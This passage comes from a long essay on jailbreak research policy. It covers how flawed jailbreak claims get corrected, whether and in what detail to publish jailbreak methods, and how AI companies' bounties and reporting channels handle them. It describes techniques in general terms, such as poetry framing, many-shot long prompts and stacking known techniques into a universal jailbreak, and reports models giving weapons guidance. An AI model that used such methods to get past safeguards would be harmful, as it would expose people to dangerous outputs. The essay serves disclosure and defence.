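The dispute also shows how a finding can lose its context. Butler and colleagues reviewed 52 papers that cited the 2023 meta-analysis and judged that 18 of them used it as evidence that corrections are ineffective. Chan and Albarracin checked the same papers and accepted only six. They disagreed partly about what counts as a misreading. One paper stated that debunking messages were "on average ineffective in stimulating belief change". Chan and Albarracin did not accept this as an error because its author was referring to their combined measure. But a reader who didn't know how they had built that measure would surely conclude that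 corrections fail. The meta-analysis had reported the effect of corrections separately.

Formal correction was also slow. The critique and the reply appeared in October 2025, more than two years after the original, although the journal had received the reply in January. A jailbreak claim about a commercial model could be out of date by the time a journal published such an exchange.

### What happens after a retraction

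Every participant in these experiments sees the correction, but many people outside the laboratory don't. Retracted papers give some idea of how many. A retraction is the strongest correction a journal can make, since it means readers should not rely on the paper.

*Continued use of retracted papers* (Hsiao and Schneider, 2022) covers 7,813 retracted papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. Hsiao and Schneider found 13,252 passages that cited one of these papers after the year of its retraction, and only 722 of those passages (5.4%) mentioned the retraction. The citations also appeared in much the same parts of articles as those made before retraction.

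The share of authors who knew about the retraction may be higher than 5.4%. Some may have known and not mentioned it, and others may have cited a part of the paper that they still thought sound. Most retracted papers also get few later citations. Half of those in the study got no more than two after the year of retraction, and three quarters got no more than six.

Publicity seems to make a large difference to whether people notice a correction. In 2010, *The Lancet* fully retracted Andrew Wakefield's paper linking the MMR vaccine to autism. A study cited by Hsiao and Schneider found that 72% of citations to the paper from 2011 to 2018 acknowledged the retraction. For two retracted papers on Covid-19, the figure was 47.5%. A famous but false jailbreak claim might therefore get an effective correction, while an obscure one that a few later papers rely on probably would not.

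Retracted papers in other fields also kept collecting citations. *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted* (2024) reports that, of 792 retracted articles with any citations, 621 were cited at least once after retraction. About 30% were cited more often after retraction than before, though this is weaker evidence of a problem than it seems, because a paper retracted quickly has little time to collect citations beforehand.

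Jailbreak research belongs mostly to computer science, where *An analysis of retracted papers in Computer Science* (2023) found that 76 of 120 retracted papers were still cited at least a year after retraction. Publishers had clearly labelled the official version of about 82% of the papers as retracted, but copies on university websites and elsewhere might carry no label. For about 56%, the publisher gave little or no explanation for the retraction. Without an explanation, readers can't tell whether the data were false, the analysis was flawed or the authors had only broken a publishing rule.

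### How someone can correct a jailbreak claim

Few jailbreak claims appear in journals, so most will never be retracted. How a claim can be corrected depends on where its author published it. Many AI papers appear first on arXiv, where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review. Software companies publish notices about flaws in their products, called security advisories. CVE is a public catalogue that gives each known software flaw a number.

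| Correction | Who can start it | What happens to the old claim | Notice to earlier readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version on arXiv | The authors | It stays available as an earlier version | None, apart from a daily list of replaced papers |
| Withdrawal from arXiv | The authors or arXiv's staff | Earlier versions normally stay available behind the notice | None |
| Journal correction or retraction | The authors or editors, often after a complaint | It normally stays online with a label or a linked notice | None, unless they check the journal or use software that flags retractions |
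| Revised security advisory | The organisation that issued it | New text replaces it, often with a short list of changes | Sometimes an email to subscribers |
| "Disputed" tag on a CVE record | Anyone, by asking the organisation responsible for the record | It stays in place beside the tag | None, unless they look up the number again |
| "Rejected" CVE record | The organisation responsible, sometimes at someone's request | A reason for the rejection replaces the description | None, unless they look up the number again |
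| Edited repository | The owner, though others can propose changes | It stays in the file's history unless the owner erases it | Usually none |
| Edited or deleted post | The author | It may vanish, or survive in screenshots | Usually none |
| Comment under a link | Anyone with an account | It stays as it was | None, unless they return to the discussion |

For most of these, only the author or publisher can change the claim itself. An outsider can complain, propose an edit or post a comment, but the original may stay unchanged. Walter and Tukachinsky found that people are more receptive to a correction from the original source, but an author who has had a viral success has little reason to write one.

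The CVE process gives outsiders more power. Each record is the responsibility of an organisation authorised to assign CVE numbers, often the software's maker. Someone who thinks a record is wrong goes to that organisation first and can then appeal to the one that supervises it. If the parties can't agree on whether the problem is a security flaw, the record can get a "disputed" tag. The CVE programme then tells readers about the disagreement and may link to both sides' accounts, but doesn't decide who is right. A record marked "rejected" should no longer be used, for example because it duplicates another or because the supposed flaw turned out not to be one. Its number remains, so anyone who finds it in an old report can look it up and learn that the record is no longer valid.

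Most jailbreaks have no shared identifier like a CVE number. A CVE record describes a flaw in a particular product. AI applications do receive CVE records, for instance when hidden instructions in an email can make an assistant leak data. But a prompt that persuades a model to answer a forbidden question does not fit this system well, because it may work on several models to different degrees and no single piece of faulty code is responsible. Two articles about the same jailbreak may give it different names, and a correction to one will not lead readers to the other.

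A comment is the easiest way to correct a claim, but readers can easily miss it. A Hacker News user tested "The Gay Jailbreak" on gpt-oss-20b and posted the result in the discussion, where someone who opened only the document would not see it. Even the onpagenews summary, which relied on the discussion, described the method as novel when it was old.

Social media sites could do more to deliver corrections, since they know who has responded to a post. In 2023, X began to notify people who had liked, reposted or replied to a post if it later received a Community Note, a correction that volunteers write and rate. X did not notify people who had only read the post.

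### Wrong claims and expired ones

A jailbreak claim can be true when its author makes it and false a week later, whereas a health claim that was false in 2014 is normally still false. If an author leaves out the version and date and writes "This prompt gets past GPT-4," the claim can become false when OpenAI changes the model or its filters. "This prompt got past the June 2023 version of GPT-4" stays true because it describes a past event.

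Wrong claims and expired claims need different corrections. Readers of a wrong claim need to know that the method never worked as described, while readers of an expired one need to know when it stopped working, and its author has nothing to retract. People use the same words for both. The Hacker News comment that "The Gay Jailbreak" "was already corrected" was about the models, but someone skimming the thread could easily have thought that the author had fixed the document.

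Readers who mistake an expired claim for a wrong one judge the researcher unfairly and overlook that a company's safeguards had a gap for a time. Readers who make the opposite mistake, and think a company patched the persona jailbreak, may keep believing the bad explanation that the persona's sexual orientation made it work. They also credit the company with closing a gap that may never have existed.

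A failed test on today's model does little to separate the two. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader thinks a claim is as likely as not to have been true when made. If it was true, there is a 20% chance that the method still works on the current model. If it was false, there is a 2% chance that a tester gets a passing answer anyway. The reader tries it, and it fails. The probability that the claim was originally true is now

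$$\frac{0.5\times 0.80}{0.5\times 0.80+0.5\times 0.98}\approx 0.45.$$

The failed test lowers the probability that the claim was true only from 50% to 45%. If the reader could test the original version with its original safeguards, where a true claim would reproduce 95% of the time, a failure would lower that probability to about 5%. The failures reported on Hacker News in May 2026 were of the first kind, which is weak evidence against the claim.

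A write-up can also be only partly wrong. The later tests of the Scots Gaelic example cast doubt on the usefulness of GPT-4's answers, but not on the finding that it engaged with many translated requests. Readers who saw only a notice calling the paper "disputed" would not know which of these claims was in doubt.

### Why jailbreak claims are hard to correct

Readers who want to check a claim about a hosted model often can't get the same version. The company may have replaced it, retired it or changed its filters without saying so. For example, an outsider who tries the Amazon researchers' technique on Fable 5 now is testing the classifier that Anthropic added in response. The fix protects users, but it also prevents the public from testing the June version.

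Claims about models that people can download are much easier to check, because the files don't change. Years after Llama 2's release, Chouldechova and colleagues could question claims about it by running it again. Nguyen and colleagues also used small open models, as did the commenter who tested the persona prompts. Published corrections may therefore make claims about open models look less reliable simply because more people can test them, while a wrong claim about a hosted model may stand because nobody can check it. Older versions of hosted models are sometimes still available, though, and StrongREJECT could send its Scots Gaelic request to the version of GPT-4 that Yong and colleagues had used.

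Repeating a test requires the prompt as well as the right model. The independent researcher who combined six published techniques identified them by number instead of name, so readers can't repeat the tests that removed one component at a time. Withholding the details may well have been responsible, but it makes any error in those tests very hard for anyone else to find.

Developers are often best placed to correct a claim, since they may have the prompts, the old model and records of its use. They also have a stake in how serious the claim sounds. Anything they publish later may not reach people who read their earlier account. Someone who had read only Anthropic's first statement on Fable 5 would have had no reason to look for the later post that mentioned exploit code.

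No catalogue of jailbreaks is as widely used as CVE is for software flaws, so someone who finds an old screenshot has to work out which model it shows, which safeguards were on and whether anyone repeated the result. The answer may be in a later paper that uses a different name for the technique, or in a comment on a site that doesn't appear in the screenshot.

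## Should the method be published, and in how much detail?

In 2026, a researcher publicly described a universal jailbreak he had built from six published techniques, but he withheld the prompt, so readers have to trust his explanation of why it worked. "The Gay Jailbreak" includes its prompts along with a doubtful explanation. Readers could test the prompts and dispute the explanation, but anyone who wanted to misuse the prompts could copy them just as easily.

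### From silence to full release

In *Why I attack* (2024), the security researcher Nicholas Carlini says that as a student at Berkeley, he found he could change the enrolment of any student who visited a web page he controlled. The system's builders were long gone, so a repair would have been slow, and students couldn't stop using it. A public warning would have helped only attackers, so he told nobody for four years. Someone could make the same case for silence about a jailbreak of an abandoned model that people still run.

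A private report goes only to whoever can fix the flaw. Carlini reported about a hundred website flaws this way, mostly without publishing them, because the developers could fix them and nobody else had much to learn from them. The same reasoning is strong for a narrow jailbreak that affects one company's model. But the public then never hears about the flaw, and the company alone judges how serious it was.

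Publishing results without the method shows outsiders how well safeguards hold up and gives attackers little help in beating them. Officials don't need to see the prompts to act on AISI's finding that it jailbroke every system it examined. But they have to trust the tester about everything a success rate can leave out.

Many researchers describe the method in general terms and withhold the prompts or code. Fang and colleagues, who built AI agents that hack websites, said this is common practice in computer security because it gives others time to put protections in place. Happe and Cito (2025), in *On the Ethics of Using LLMs for Offensive Security*, quote Fang and colleagues' view that the downsides of a full public release outweigh the benefits.

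The protection gained by withholding prompts depends on how much the published description reveals. One team found that requests written as poetry got past many models' safeguards, succeeding 62% of the time overall. The team withheld the poems as "too dangerous to share with the public", according to Engadget's *AI chatbots can be tricked with poetry to ignore their safety guardrails*. But it had already named poetic form as the cause, so withholding the poems may hinder attempts to check the finding more than it hinders misuse.

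Supporters of full release think secrecy favours the strongest attackers. Douglas McKee of the security company Rapid7 argues in SC Media's *The case for publishing proof-of-concept code in an AI world* that capable attackers will write their own exploits whether or not researchers publish any. If researchers hold back, defenders have no working code to test their protections against. Scientists add that others must be able to repeat a result. Zhang and colleagues, whom Happe and Cito quote, conceded that openness doesn't guarantee this but warned that "obscurity can ensure irreproducibility". Happe and Cito reviewed 15 AI hacking systems and found that the developers of 10 had released their code or other materials.

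### How software researchers came to set deadlines

Full disclosure became popular in the early 2000s because software makers often delayed the publication of flaws or threatened to sue the people who found them. Happe and Cito note that researchers often turn to full disclosure after a bad experience reporting a flaw privately.

Under coordinated disclosure, a software maker could delay publication indefinitely by never finishing the fix, so researchers began to set deadlines. Since 2021, Project Zero, Google's team of flaw-finders, has given makers 90 days to release a fix and then waited another 30 days before publishing the details. Makers can ask for 14 extra days, but if attackers are already using the flaw, they get seven days instead of 90. The Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to makers, allows 120 days. People used to call coordinated disclosure "responsible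 disclosure", but the industry now prefers "coordinated" because the old name implied that every other choice was irresponsible.

Carlini has applied the same approach to AI. When his team found that ChatGPT could reveal parts of its training data, it gave OpenAI 90 days before publishing. The team also found a way to copy part of a company's model, and OpenAI fixed the problem before the paper came out. Someone who had independently discovered the attack published it a week later, so withholding the paper would have kept the attack secret for only about another week.

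A publication deadline puts pressure on the maker to fix the flaw, because attackers can't use a flaw that is fixed before it is published. If the maker can't fix it, the deadline only sets the date when attackers learn about it.

### What follows the release of a working exploit

McKee begins his column with a case that seems to count against his argument. In December 2025, attackers used a public exploit for React2Shell, a critical flaw in a widely used set of web tools, to target more than 50 organisations within hours. One incident can't show how many of those attacks would have happened without the public exploit, so larger samples are more informative.

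Public exploits are fairly rare but tend to appear quickly. In *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines*, Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2020) found public exploits for 3,164 of 75,807 software flaws. The median time to publication was two days and the mean was 91, so a minority must have appeared much later.

Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction Volume 7* covers almost 60,000 security flaws published from 2017 to 2020. Kenna, which sells software for managing them, commissioned the analysis from the Cyentia Institute, a research firm. Exploit code existed for 6.5% of the flaws, security sensors recorded attacks on 3.7%, and 1.3% had both. Attackers therefore used about 20% of the flaws with exploit code and 2.6% of those without. Among the flaws attackers used, those with exploit code had nearly 15 times as much attack activity, across six times as many organisations.

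The study also compared flaws whose exploit code came out before the patch with those whose patch came first. When the exploit came first, attacks happened an average of 98 days earlier. Organisations took an average of 63 days to patch these flaws, compared with 53 when the patch came first, although supporters of early release might expect it to speed up patching. Rules for detecting the attacks also tended to arrive later.

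Kenna Security went too far when it concluded that releasing exploits before patches harms defenders and claimed to have ruled out every other explanation. The 98 days are counted from the release of the patch, so a late patch alone would make the attacks look early. People also don't choose at random which flaws to write exploits for. An easily exploited flaw in popular software attracts both researchers and criminals, and some exploit code may appear early because attacks have already begun. Even so, the figures don't support the idea that early release speeds up repairs.

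Coordinated disclosure often fails to prevent attacks. In *The CVE Wayback Machine*, Pauley, Barford and McDaniel (2023) used a constantly changing set of cloud servers to record attacks on 63 newly published flaws between March 2021 and March 2023. Attacks on critical flaws sometimes began very soon after the announcement. Developers discussed the fix for Log4Shell in public, and attackers began using the flaw before most users had received a formal warning or a patch.

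Disclosure worked only 56% of the time, measured by whether events happened in the right order, such as a fix before an attack. But Pauley and colleagues estimated that existing network filters, which recognise and block known attacks, would have stopped 95% of the attack traffic. The 95% figure may be more useful for jailbreaks, because a classifier in front of a chatbot does a similar job to a network filter.

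There seems to be no comparable study of jailbreaks. Requests to a hosted model go straight to its developer, so outsiders can't record them the way Pauley and colleagues recorded attacks on their servers. People who run a downloaded model leave no public trace. A developer could count how many users tried a published prompt before and after it came out, and how many got a harmful answer. Until one does, the claims that publication helps criminals and that criminals already know the methods both rest mostly on analogies with software.

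### Does the case for openness in software apply to jailbreaks?

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, offer a way to test such analogies. They ask whether attackers would get the knowledge without publication and whether they could use it. They ask the same about defenders, and also how many people would work on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it. Publication helps defenders on balance when the answers favour them over attackers.

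The attackers who gain most from a published method are those skilled enough to use it but not to discover it, a group in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone." Ready-made exploit code widens this zone to include people with very little skill, as does a jailbreak that works by copying and pasting a prompt.

Publishing a software flaw usually helps defenders more than attackers. Makers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers can install it automatically. New flaws are also easy enough to find that attackers may well discover the same one on their own.

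Locks are a less favourable case. In 2003, a computer security researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary one. The only simple and complete fix was to replace the whole master-key system, and locksmiths called him irresponsible.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research. But they were thinking of harms such as fake voices and machine-written propaganda, which exploit people's trust and are hard to "patch". Jailbreaks exploit a computer system that a company often controls, so the questions Shevlane and Dafoe asked are more relevant to jailbreaks than their conclusion is.

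| Question | Software flaw | Jailbreak of a hosted model | Jailbreak of a downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone fix it? | Usually, and completely | The developer can block the technique, but variants may survive | Not in copies that people already have |
| How fast does the fix spread? | Months, if each organisation has to install it | Immediately, for all users | Only as people switch to a newer model |
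| Would attackers find it anyway? | Often | It depends on how much expert time it takes | Often, or they could retrain the model instead |
| Does it work on other companies' products? | Usually not | Sometimes | Sometimes |

The developer of a hosted model can protect every user at once, which is a clear advantage over ordinary software. Anthropic's new classifier covered every user of Fable 5 as soon as the model returned. In Kenna Security's data on software flaws, half of the instances of a flaw were still open after about 100 days, because each organisation had to apply the patch. Unlike most software patches, however, a classifier doesn't remove the flaw itself and blocks only the attempts it recognises.

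People who agree that a flaw can't be fully fixed may still draw opposite conclusions. Carlini wants researchers to publish unpatchable flaws at once, because delay only lets more people come to depend on a broken system. The security writer Disesdi Susanna Cox wants testers to stop posting libraries of attack prompts, because no patch exists and an attacker can start from a published prompt and vary it endlessly. (Cox was writing about prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into what a model reads, but her argument covers jailbreaks too.)

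The two positions are compatible if we consider who would be harmed and what they could do with a warning. One of Carlini's examples is a tool that alters artists' images to stop AI companies from training on them. Artists who hear that the tool doesn't work can stop relying on it. But if a chatbot will explain how to make a weapon, potential victims can do almost nothing with the warning, so Carlini's reason for publishing quickly mostly doesn't apply. It does apply when a business is about to launch a support assistant for customers and could still change its plans.

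Miessler (2025), in *Thoughts on Prompt Injection OPSEC*, replied to Cox that a defence that stops 50% to 90% of attacks is worth having even if it can never be complete. He also argued that capable attackers already know how to combine and vary prompts automatically. Much of his argument depends on the claim that sharing helps defenders more than attackers, but the evidence he cited for it is weak. It came from research by his own AI system, and he described the results as mixed.

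A method that some attackers already know may be new to others. The researcher behind the six-technique jailbreak got it working on one model in two or three hours, though he started from a prompt he had written for another purpose. Someone else independently published a similar jailbreak a little later. A skilled attacker could probably develop one too, but most people couldn't. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging publication only by its effect on the most capable attackers, as McKee and Miessler tend to do.

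The last row of the table points to a problem that software researchers seldom face, which is that one jailbreak can work on several companies' models. Without any adjustment for particular models, the six-technique prompt succeeded 84% to 100% of the time on nine of 23 models, and those nine came from five developers. It never fully succeeded on Anthropic's newer models. Meade and colleagues, by contrast, found that computer-generated strings didn't transfer reliably, so an author has to test for transfer rather than assume it. If a jailbreak does transfer, one company's fix leaves the others' users exposed, and a single deadline has to suit the slowest developer as well as the fastest. Publication could help the other developers, but private briefings would do that with less risk.

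### Would anyone learn much from another jailbreak?

In *Do not write that jailbreak paper* (2025), the essay that compared the field to ImageNet, Javier Rando asks authors to decide whether they have found a new kind of weakness or only a better way to exploit a known one. He offers research on buffer overflows, memory errors that can let attackers take over a program, as an example to follow. After the first famous article on them, the influential work introduced fundamentally new attacks or defences, and researchers did not write hundreds of papers about slightly different overflow attacks. Rando notes that people who test language models still use the original character strings of Zou and colleagues and ignore the slightly improved versions that followed.

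A 2025 workshop talk, *How (not) to hack AI?*, complained that studies of sophisticated automated attacks take up too much of the literature, and that few of their authors consider whether the jailbreaks they find matter for real safety problems.

Rando later added replies from colleagues. Some said that authors are poor judges of their own work's importance, so reviewers should help judge it. Others argued that even incremental papers train researchers and build knowledge that could lead to a breakthrough. Rando largely agreed with both but would rather see people gain that experience on more promising problems. A third reply was that models are becoming harder to jailbreak. Rando thought most of that progress came from companies adding components around their closed systems, and that a determined attacker could still break all of these systems.

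If defenders would learn very little from a paper, even a small risk of misuse is a good reason not to publish it. But if they would learn little from a minor variation on a known jailbreak, attackers probably would too. Rando's essay is therefore more persuasive about which projects to start than about which finished results to keep secret.

His test may also undervalue some unoriginal work. The six-technique jailbreak contained nothing new, so it would probably fail the test. But it showed that old techniques worked on some developers' recent models and not on others', which is useful for customers and regulators to know.

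### Why Anthropic published its own jailbreak in 2024

In April 2024, Anthropic announced that it had found a jailbreak that took advantage of the very long prompts newer models could accept. It worked on Anthropic's own models and on other companies'. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) explains the method openly and links to a paper with the technical details. Before publishing, the company briefed other developers and academics confidentially and added some protections to its own systems. It gave four reasons for going public:

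1. The jailbreak was hard to fix, and more researchers working on it might find a solution sooner.
2. Anthropic wanted developers to get used to sharing such findings with one another.
3. The method was simple and shorter versions of it were already public, so other people would probably discover it soon.
4. Models were not yet capable of truly catastrophic harm, so it was better to deal with the problem before they were.

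No complete fix existed at the time. Extra training only delayed the jailbreak, though one method of screening and changing prompts cut its success rate from 61% to 2% in one test. Publishing at that point was early by the standards of software disclosure, but a full fix could have taken years. It probably also helped that Anthropic had protected its own models first and that the flaw affected its competitors' models too.

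Researchers can reasonably defend publishing a method by arguing that attackers would find it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe reject a similar excuse, that another research group would soon publish it. If every group reasoned that way, they would all publish, so Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to ask which decision they would like the whole field to make.

Anthropic's fourth reason has weakened the most, because it depended on what models could do in 2024. By June 2026, the company was describing a model that could exploit software flaws better than nearly every human expert. A developer that finds a similar jailbreak today can't simply cite the 2024 decision as a precedent.

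### What one researcher withheld in 2026

The researcher behind the six-technique jailbreak was building a tool to produce training data for systems that monitor AI agents, and he planned to release the code. Then he noticed that only a few hours of changes would turn one of the tool's prompts into a universal jailbreak. If he hadn't checked, he would have unknowingly published most of a jailbreak.

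His public account gives the success rate for each model, the list of test requests, the judge and the settings. It also names the broad types of technique and cites earlier papers on them. He withheld the prompt, how the techniques fitted together and what each component in the removal tests was. He also cut quantities and procedures from the sample answers.

He gave four reasons for publishing this much. Earlier papers had described every technique. The results would quickly reach defenders and the public. The full prompt, which he considered the main danger, would stay private. And since September 2025 he had been trying to tell the affected developers, where he could find a way to reach them.

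The first reason is weaker than it looks. His main finding was that known techniques can work in combination on models that should already resist each one. If so, the combination isn't necessarily public just because each technique is. Shevlane and Dafoe's objection applies here too, since any author can say that a paper adds only a little to what is known.

The private warnings to developers are a better justification for publishing. Every developer had far longer than the 90 days that Project Zero allows. Some had fixed the problem by the time he published, while others had kept releasing vulnerable new models. Software researchers developed disclosure deadlines for this situation, and he still released much less than most of them would have.

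He was not sure he had chosen the right level of detail. He worried that even his general description might be enough for someone to rebuild the jailbreak. Naming the most vulnerable models informs the public and puts pressure on their developers, but it also shows attackers which models to target. He was reassured partly by FAR.AI, which had recently published findings on combined techniques in similar detail. He also thought an independent researcher shouldn't have to make such a decision alone.

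The unredacted version "may" be available to AI safety institutes and affected developers who ask for it and give their name, organisation and intended use.

### When the missing context is the recipe

Misleading write-ups usually need more context, and most of that context is safe to publish. A few details would correct readers' misunderstandings but also help attackers.

| Detail | Mistake it prevents | What an attacker gains |
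|---|---|---|
| Model version, date and active safeguards | Thinking that the result applies to today's product | Some idea of which models to try |
| Number of tries, and the success rate for plain requests | Crediting the technique with what repetition achieved | A reason to keep trying |
| The fact that a second, unnamed technique was necessary | Crediting the advertised technique with everything | A hint to combine techniques |
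| The name and contribution of each technique | Believing the wrong explanation | The ingredients, and which ones to leave out |
| The exact prompt | Relying on the author's word for the rest | A finished jailbreak |

The first two rows cover most of the conditions whose omission makes success rates misleading, so an author can rarely cite security as a reason to leave them out. The conflict between security and full reporting becomes serious when the author has to explain why a combined prompt works.

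A good component-removal test is especially awkward to publish because it shows which parts of the prompt matter. This corrects a false explanation, but an attacker could also use it to decide what to keep, what to drop and where to look for a substitute. Readers of the six-technique study know that one component was crucial on Claude 3.7 Sonnet but not which one, so they can't judge whether the researcher described it fairly or whether removing it also removed something else.

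Redaction has little effect on developers who received the private report. It mainly affects other researchers, journalists and officials, who are also the people most likely to notice if a developer plays down the finding or an author exaggerates it. If "The Gay Jailbreak" had included only its theory and not the prompts, the theory would have been much harder to challenge.

Publishing an old prompt that works only on old models is probably worth the risk, because it lets readers check the finding. When a universal jailbreak still gets weapons instructions from current models, it is better to withhold the method. This leaves the explanation of the jailbreak in doubt, but one reader's mistaken theory does much less damage than one successful attack.

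### Letting someone else check

One compromise is to show the full method only to people the author has vetted. Companies that sell software for simulating attacks already do something similar, often checking a buyer's background first, according to Happe and Cito. The six-technique researcher's request form could serve the same purpose, but only if someone verifies the names and stated intentions, which are easy to fake. Only affected developers and safety institutes are eligible, which excludes an academic who doubts the component results, and the developers have an interest in how serious the jailbreak looks.

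Independent replication would be more useful to readers. The author would give the prompt to a tester with no stake in the result. The tester would repeat the comparison with plain requests and the component-removal tests, then publish the numbers without the prompt. Readers would then have to trust the tester instead of the author, whose reputation depends on the finding.

The six-technique jailbreak has been partly checked. A biologist at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, read a sample of the biological answers from Gemini and Grok models. The biologist found some instructions incomplete or scientifically flawed, but judged that the models had given extensive, usable detail on high-risk subjects, which supports the claim that the output was dangerous. FAR.AI's separate experiments support the claim that combining known techniques works. Neither check tested which of the six techniques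 mattered.

An outside reviewer also has to publish enough for others to judge the technique. Katie Moussouris's account of the secret Amazon report corrected some exaggerations but gave no success rate, so outsiders still couldn't tell how well the technique worked. An author who arranges a confidential check should agree with the reviewer beforehand on which figures the reviewer will publish.

The compromise with the smallest downside is to state that a condition exists without explaining how to meet it. A paper could say, "The prompt also uses a second technique, which we are withholding. Without it, success falls from 60% to 3%." Readers would then know not to credit the advertised technique with the whole result. An attacker would learn that a combination was necessary, but it is already public knowledge that combining techniques can help. Anthropic reported in 2024 that its own jailbreak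 became more effective when combined with others.

Readers can't verify such a sentence, and an author could use it to make a weak claim harder to dispute. But if a sceptic tries the advertised technique alone and it fails, the sentence gives them a reason not to declare the whole jailbreak false.

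## Where can researchers report first, and what may they say afterwards?

In late 2026, how easily a researcher can privately report a jailbreak to someone who can fix it depends on the subject and the company. Anyone can report a jailbreak that gets Claude Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks, and publish it later. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks that extract help with biological weapons, but the finder must first sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which limits what they may say. Researchers report most other jailbreaks through an email address or a feedback button.

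### What each company accepts

Many technology companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws in their software, but jailbreaks usually don't qualify. The public bounty for safety problems that OpenAI (2026) launched in March excludes jailbreaks, though the company will consider exceptions for flaws that lead directly to user harm and have a specific fix. Anthropic also excludes jailbreaks from its general bug bounty and asks people to report them to a separate email address.

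OpenAI and Anthropic both run private bounties for universal jailbreaks that extract dangerous biological information. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned a temporary bounty into an ongoing one and doubled the top reward to $50,000. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, the temporary version, offered the full prize to the first person to find a single prompt that got answers to all five test questions from a clean chat without triggering moderation. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak. Participants get the test questions and free access to a model protected by the same classifiers as the company's most advanced public model.

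Anthropic is much more open about cyberattacks. After the Fable 5 shutdown, it invited security researchers to submit possible cyber jailbreaks of the model. Anyone can submit without an NDA, but Anthropic doesn't pay, according to an August essay for AI Frontiers by Rich Barton-Cooper, who has found several universal jailbreaks, and Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI.

| Channel | Who can use it | Top payment | May the finder publish? | May the finder tell other developers? |
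|---|---|---:|---|---|
| OpenAI's biological bounty | Accepted applicants who sign an NDA | $50,000 | Only with OpenAI's consent | Only with OpenAI's consent |
| Anthropic's biological bounty | Accepted applicants who sign an NDA | $35,000 | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix | Only with Anthropic's consent |
| Anthropic's cyber programme for Fable 5 | Anyone | None | Yes, after agreeing on the timing | Yes |
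| Anthropic's email address for other jailbreaks | Anyone | None offered | Unclear | Unclear |
| Google's feedback button and legal form | Any user | None offered | No NDA | No NDA |
| SpaceXAI's safety email address | Anyone | None offered | No NDA | No NDA |
| Meta | No jailbreak programme | None offered | No NDA | No NDA |

The NDAs cause particular trouble when one jailbreak works on several companies' models. A bounty participant who tries the same prompt on Google's Gemini learns something new about Gemini, but can't report it to Google without revealing a prompt the NDA covers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the legal position ambiguous.

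They also describe the two private bounties as covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the companies' own terms mention only biology. A jailbreak that gives instructions for a chemical weapon would therefore seem to fall outside both.

Someone who isn't accepted into Anthropic's bounty, or won't sign, can still use the email address, but it is less clear what protection they would have. Anthropic's general policy covers software vulnerabilities and puts jailbreaks out of scope. For vulnerability reports, Anthropic promises to acknowledge them within three business days, supports researchers' right to publish once they have agreed on the timing, and promises not to take legal action over good-faith research (a "safe harbour").

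Google's bounty for its AI products covers some attacks made through prompts. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that Google defines four categories of prompt attack, accepts three of them and directs content violations to other channels.

### What happened to reports outside the bounties

In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak of its models. He attached screenshots of harmful answers, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He wrote in AI Frontiers that he received only an automated response.

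This is one person's experience with one company, and someone may have read his message despite the automated reply. But he couldn't find out whether anyone had, or whether the company fixed the problem. Barton-Cooper and Gleave then tried Google's channels. One was a thumbs-down button with labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe". The other was a form for reporting illegal content, which warned that Google might take no action. Both were for complaints about a particular answer and had no place to describe a method that produces many such answers.

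Good contacts help researchers only to a limited extent. FAR.AI tests models for several developers before release, and Gleave knows people at other developers. He and Barton-Cooper write that companies listen to FAR.AI but dispute how serious its findings are, set their own timetables for fixes and don't guarantee that they will act.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may explain some of the silence. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a developer might avoid documenting a risk because the record could later help someone prove negligence. OpenAI testified in April 2026 for a bill that would limit developers' liability for mass harm, and later withdrew its support. The testimony shows that at least one company worries about liability, but not that any company ignored a report because of it. Ignoring a report would also be a poor legal strategy, because the sender keeps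 a copy and the lack of a reply could look worse in court than an honest record of the problem.

### Why companies want control

The best reason for secrecy is that a working jailbreak can help someone hurt people before the company fixes it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this and want NDAs to keep covering full prompts and harmful answers. Keeping the test questions secret is also sensible, because a company can't learn much about its safeguards from questions that everyone has practised on.

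Google instead argues that disclosure programmes are the wrong tool for jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". A software engineer can often repair a faulty line of code, but making a model refuse more may also make it less useful. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Anthropic's experience with Fable 5 supports both sides. The company trained a classifier against the Amazon technique within weeks, but the classifier also flagged more harmless coding requests. Researchers should still have somewhere to report a flaw, even if it takes years to fix.

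Open channels also attract bad reports. Google's *Expanding Transparency* says that the company's software bounty now gets 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, and that the average report is three times as long, because people use AI agents to find flaws and write them up. A jailbreak channel could be worse, because anyone can produce a rude answer and a screenshot. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks that only yield bad language or facts that are easy to find with a search engine. Selecting participants in advance keeps out most bad reports, but also excludes competent people the company doesn't know.

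These reasons justify vetting people and delaying publication, but they don't explain why Anthropic's participants need permission to discuss a jailbreak, even in general terms, after the company has fixed it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that the NDAs protect companies' reputations more than they protect the public. Another possible reason is caution, since a fixed jailbreak can sometimes work again with small changes.

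### Who decides how serious a finding is

The company that receives a jailbreak report usually also decides how severe the jailbreak is. Anthropic pays on a sliding scale, using an internal rubric that participants can't see to judge how detailed and accurate the model's answers are, and decides at its "sole criteria and discretion". Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that standards differ so much that one developer could treat a flaw as top severity when another would hardly react.

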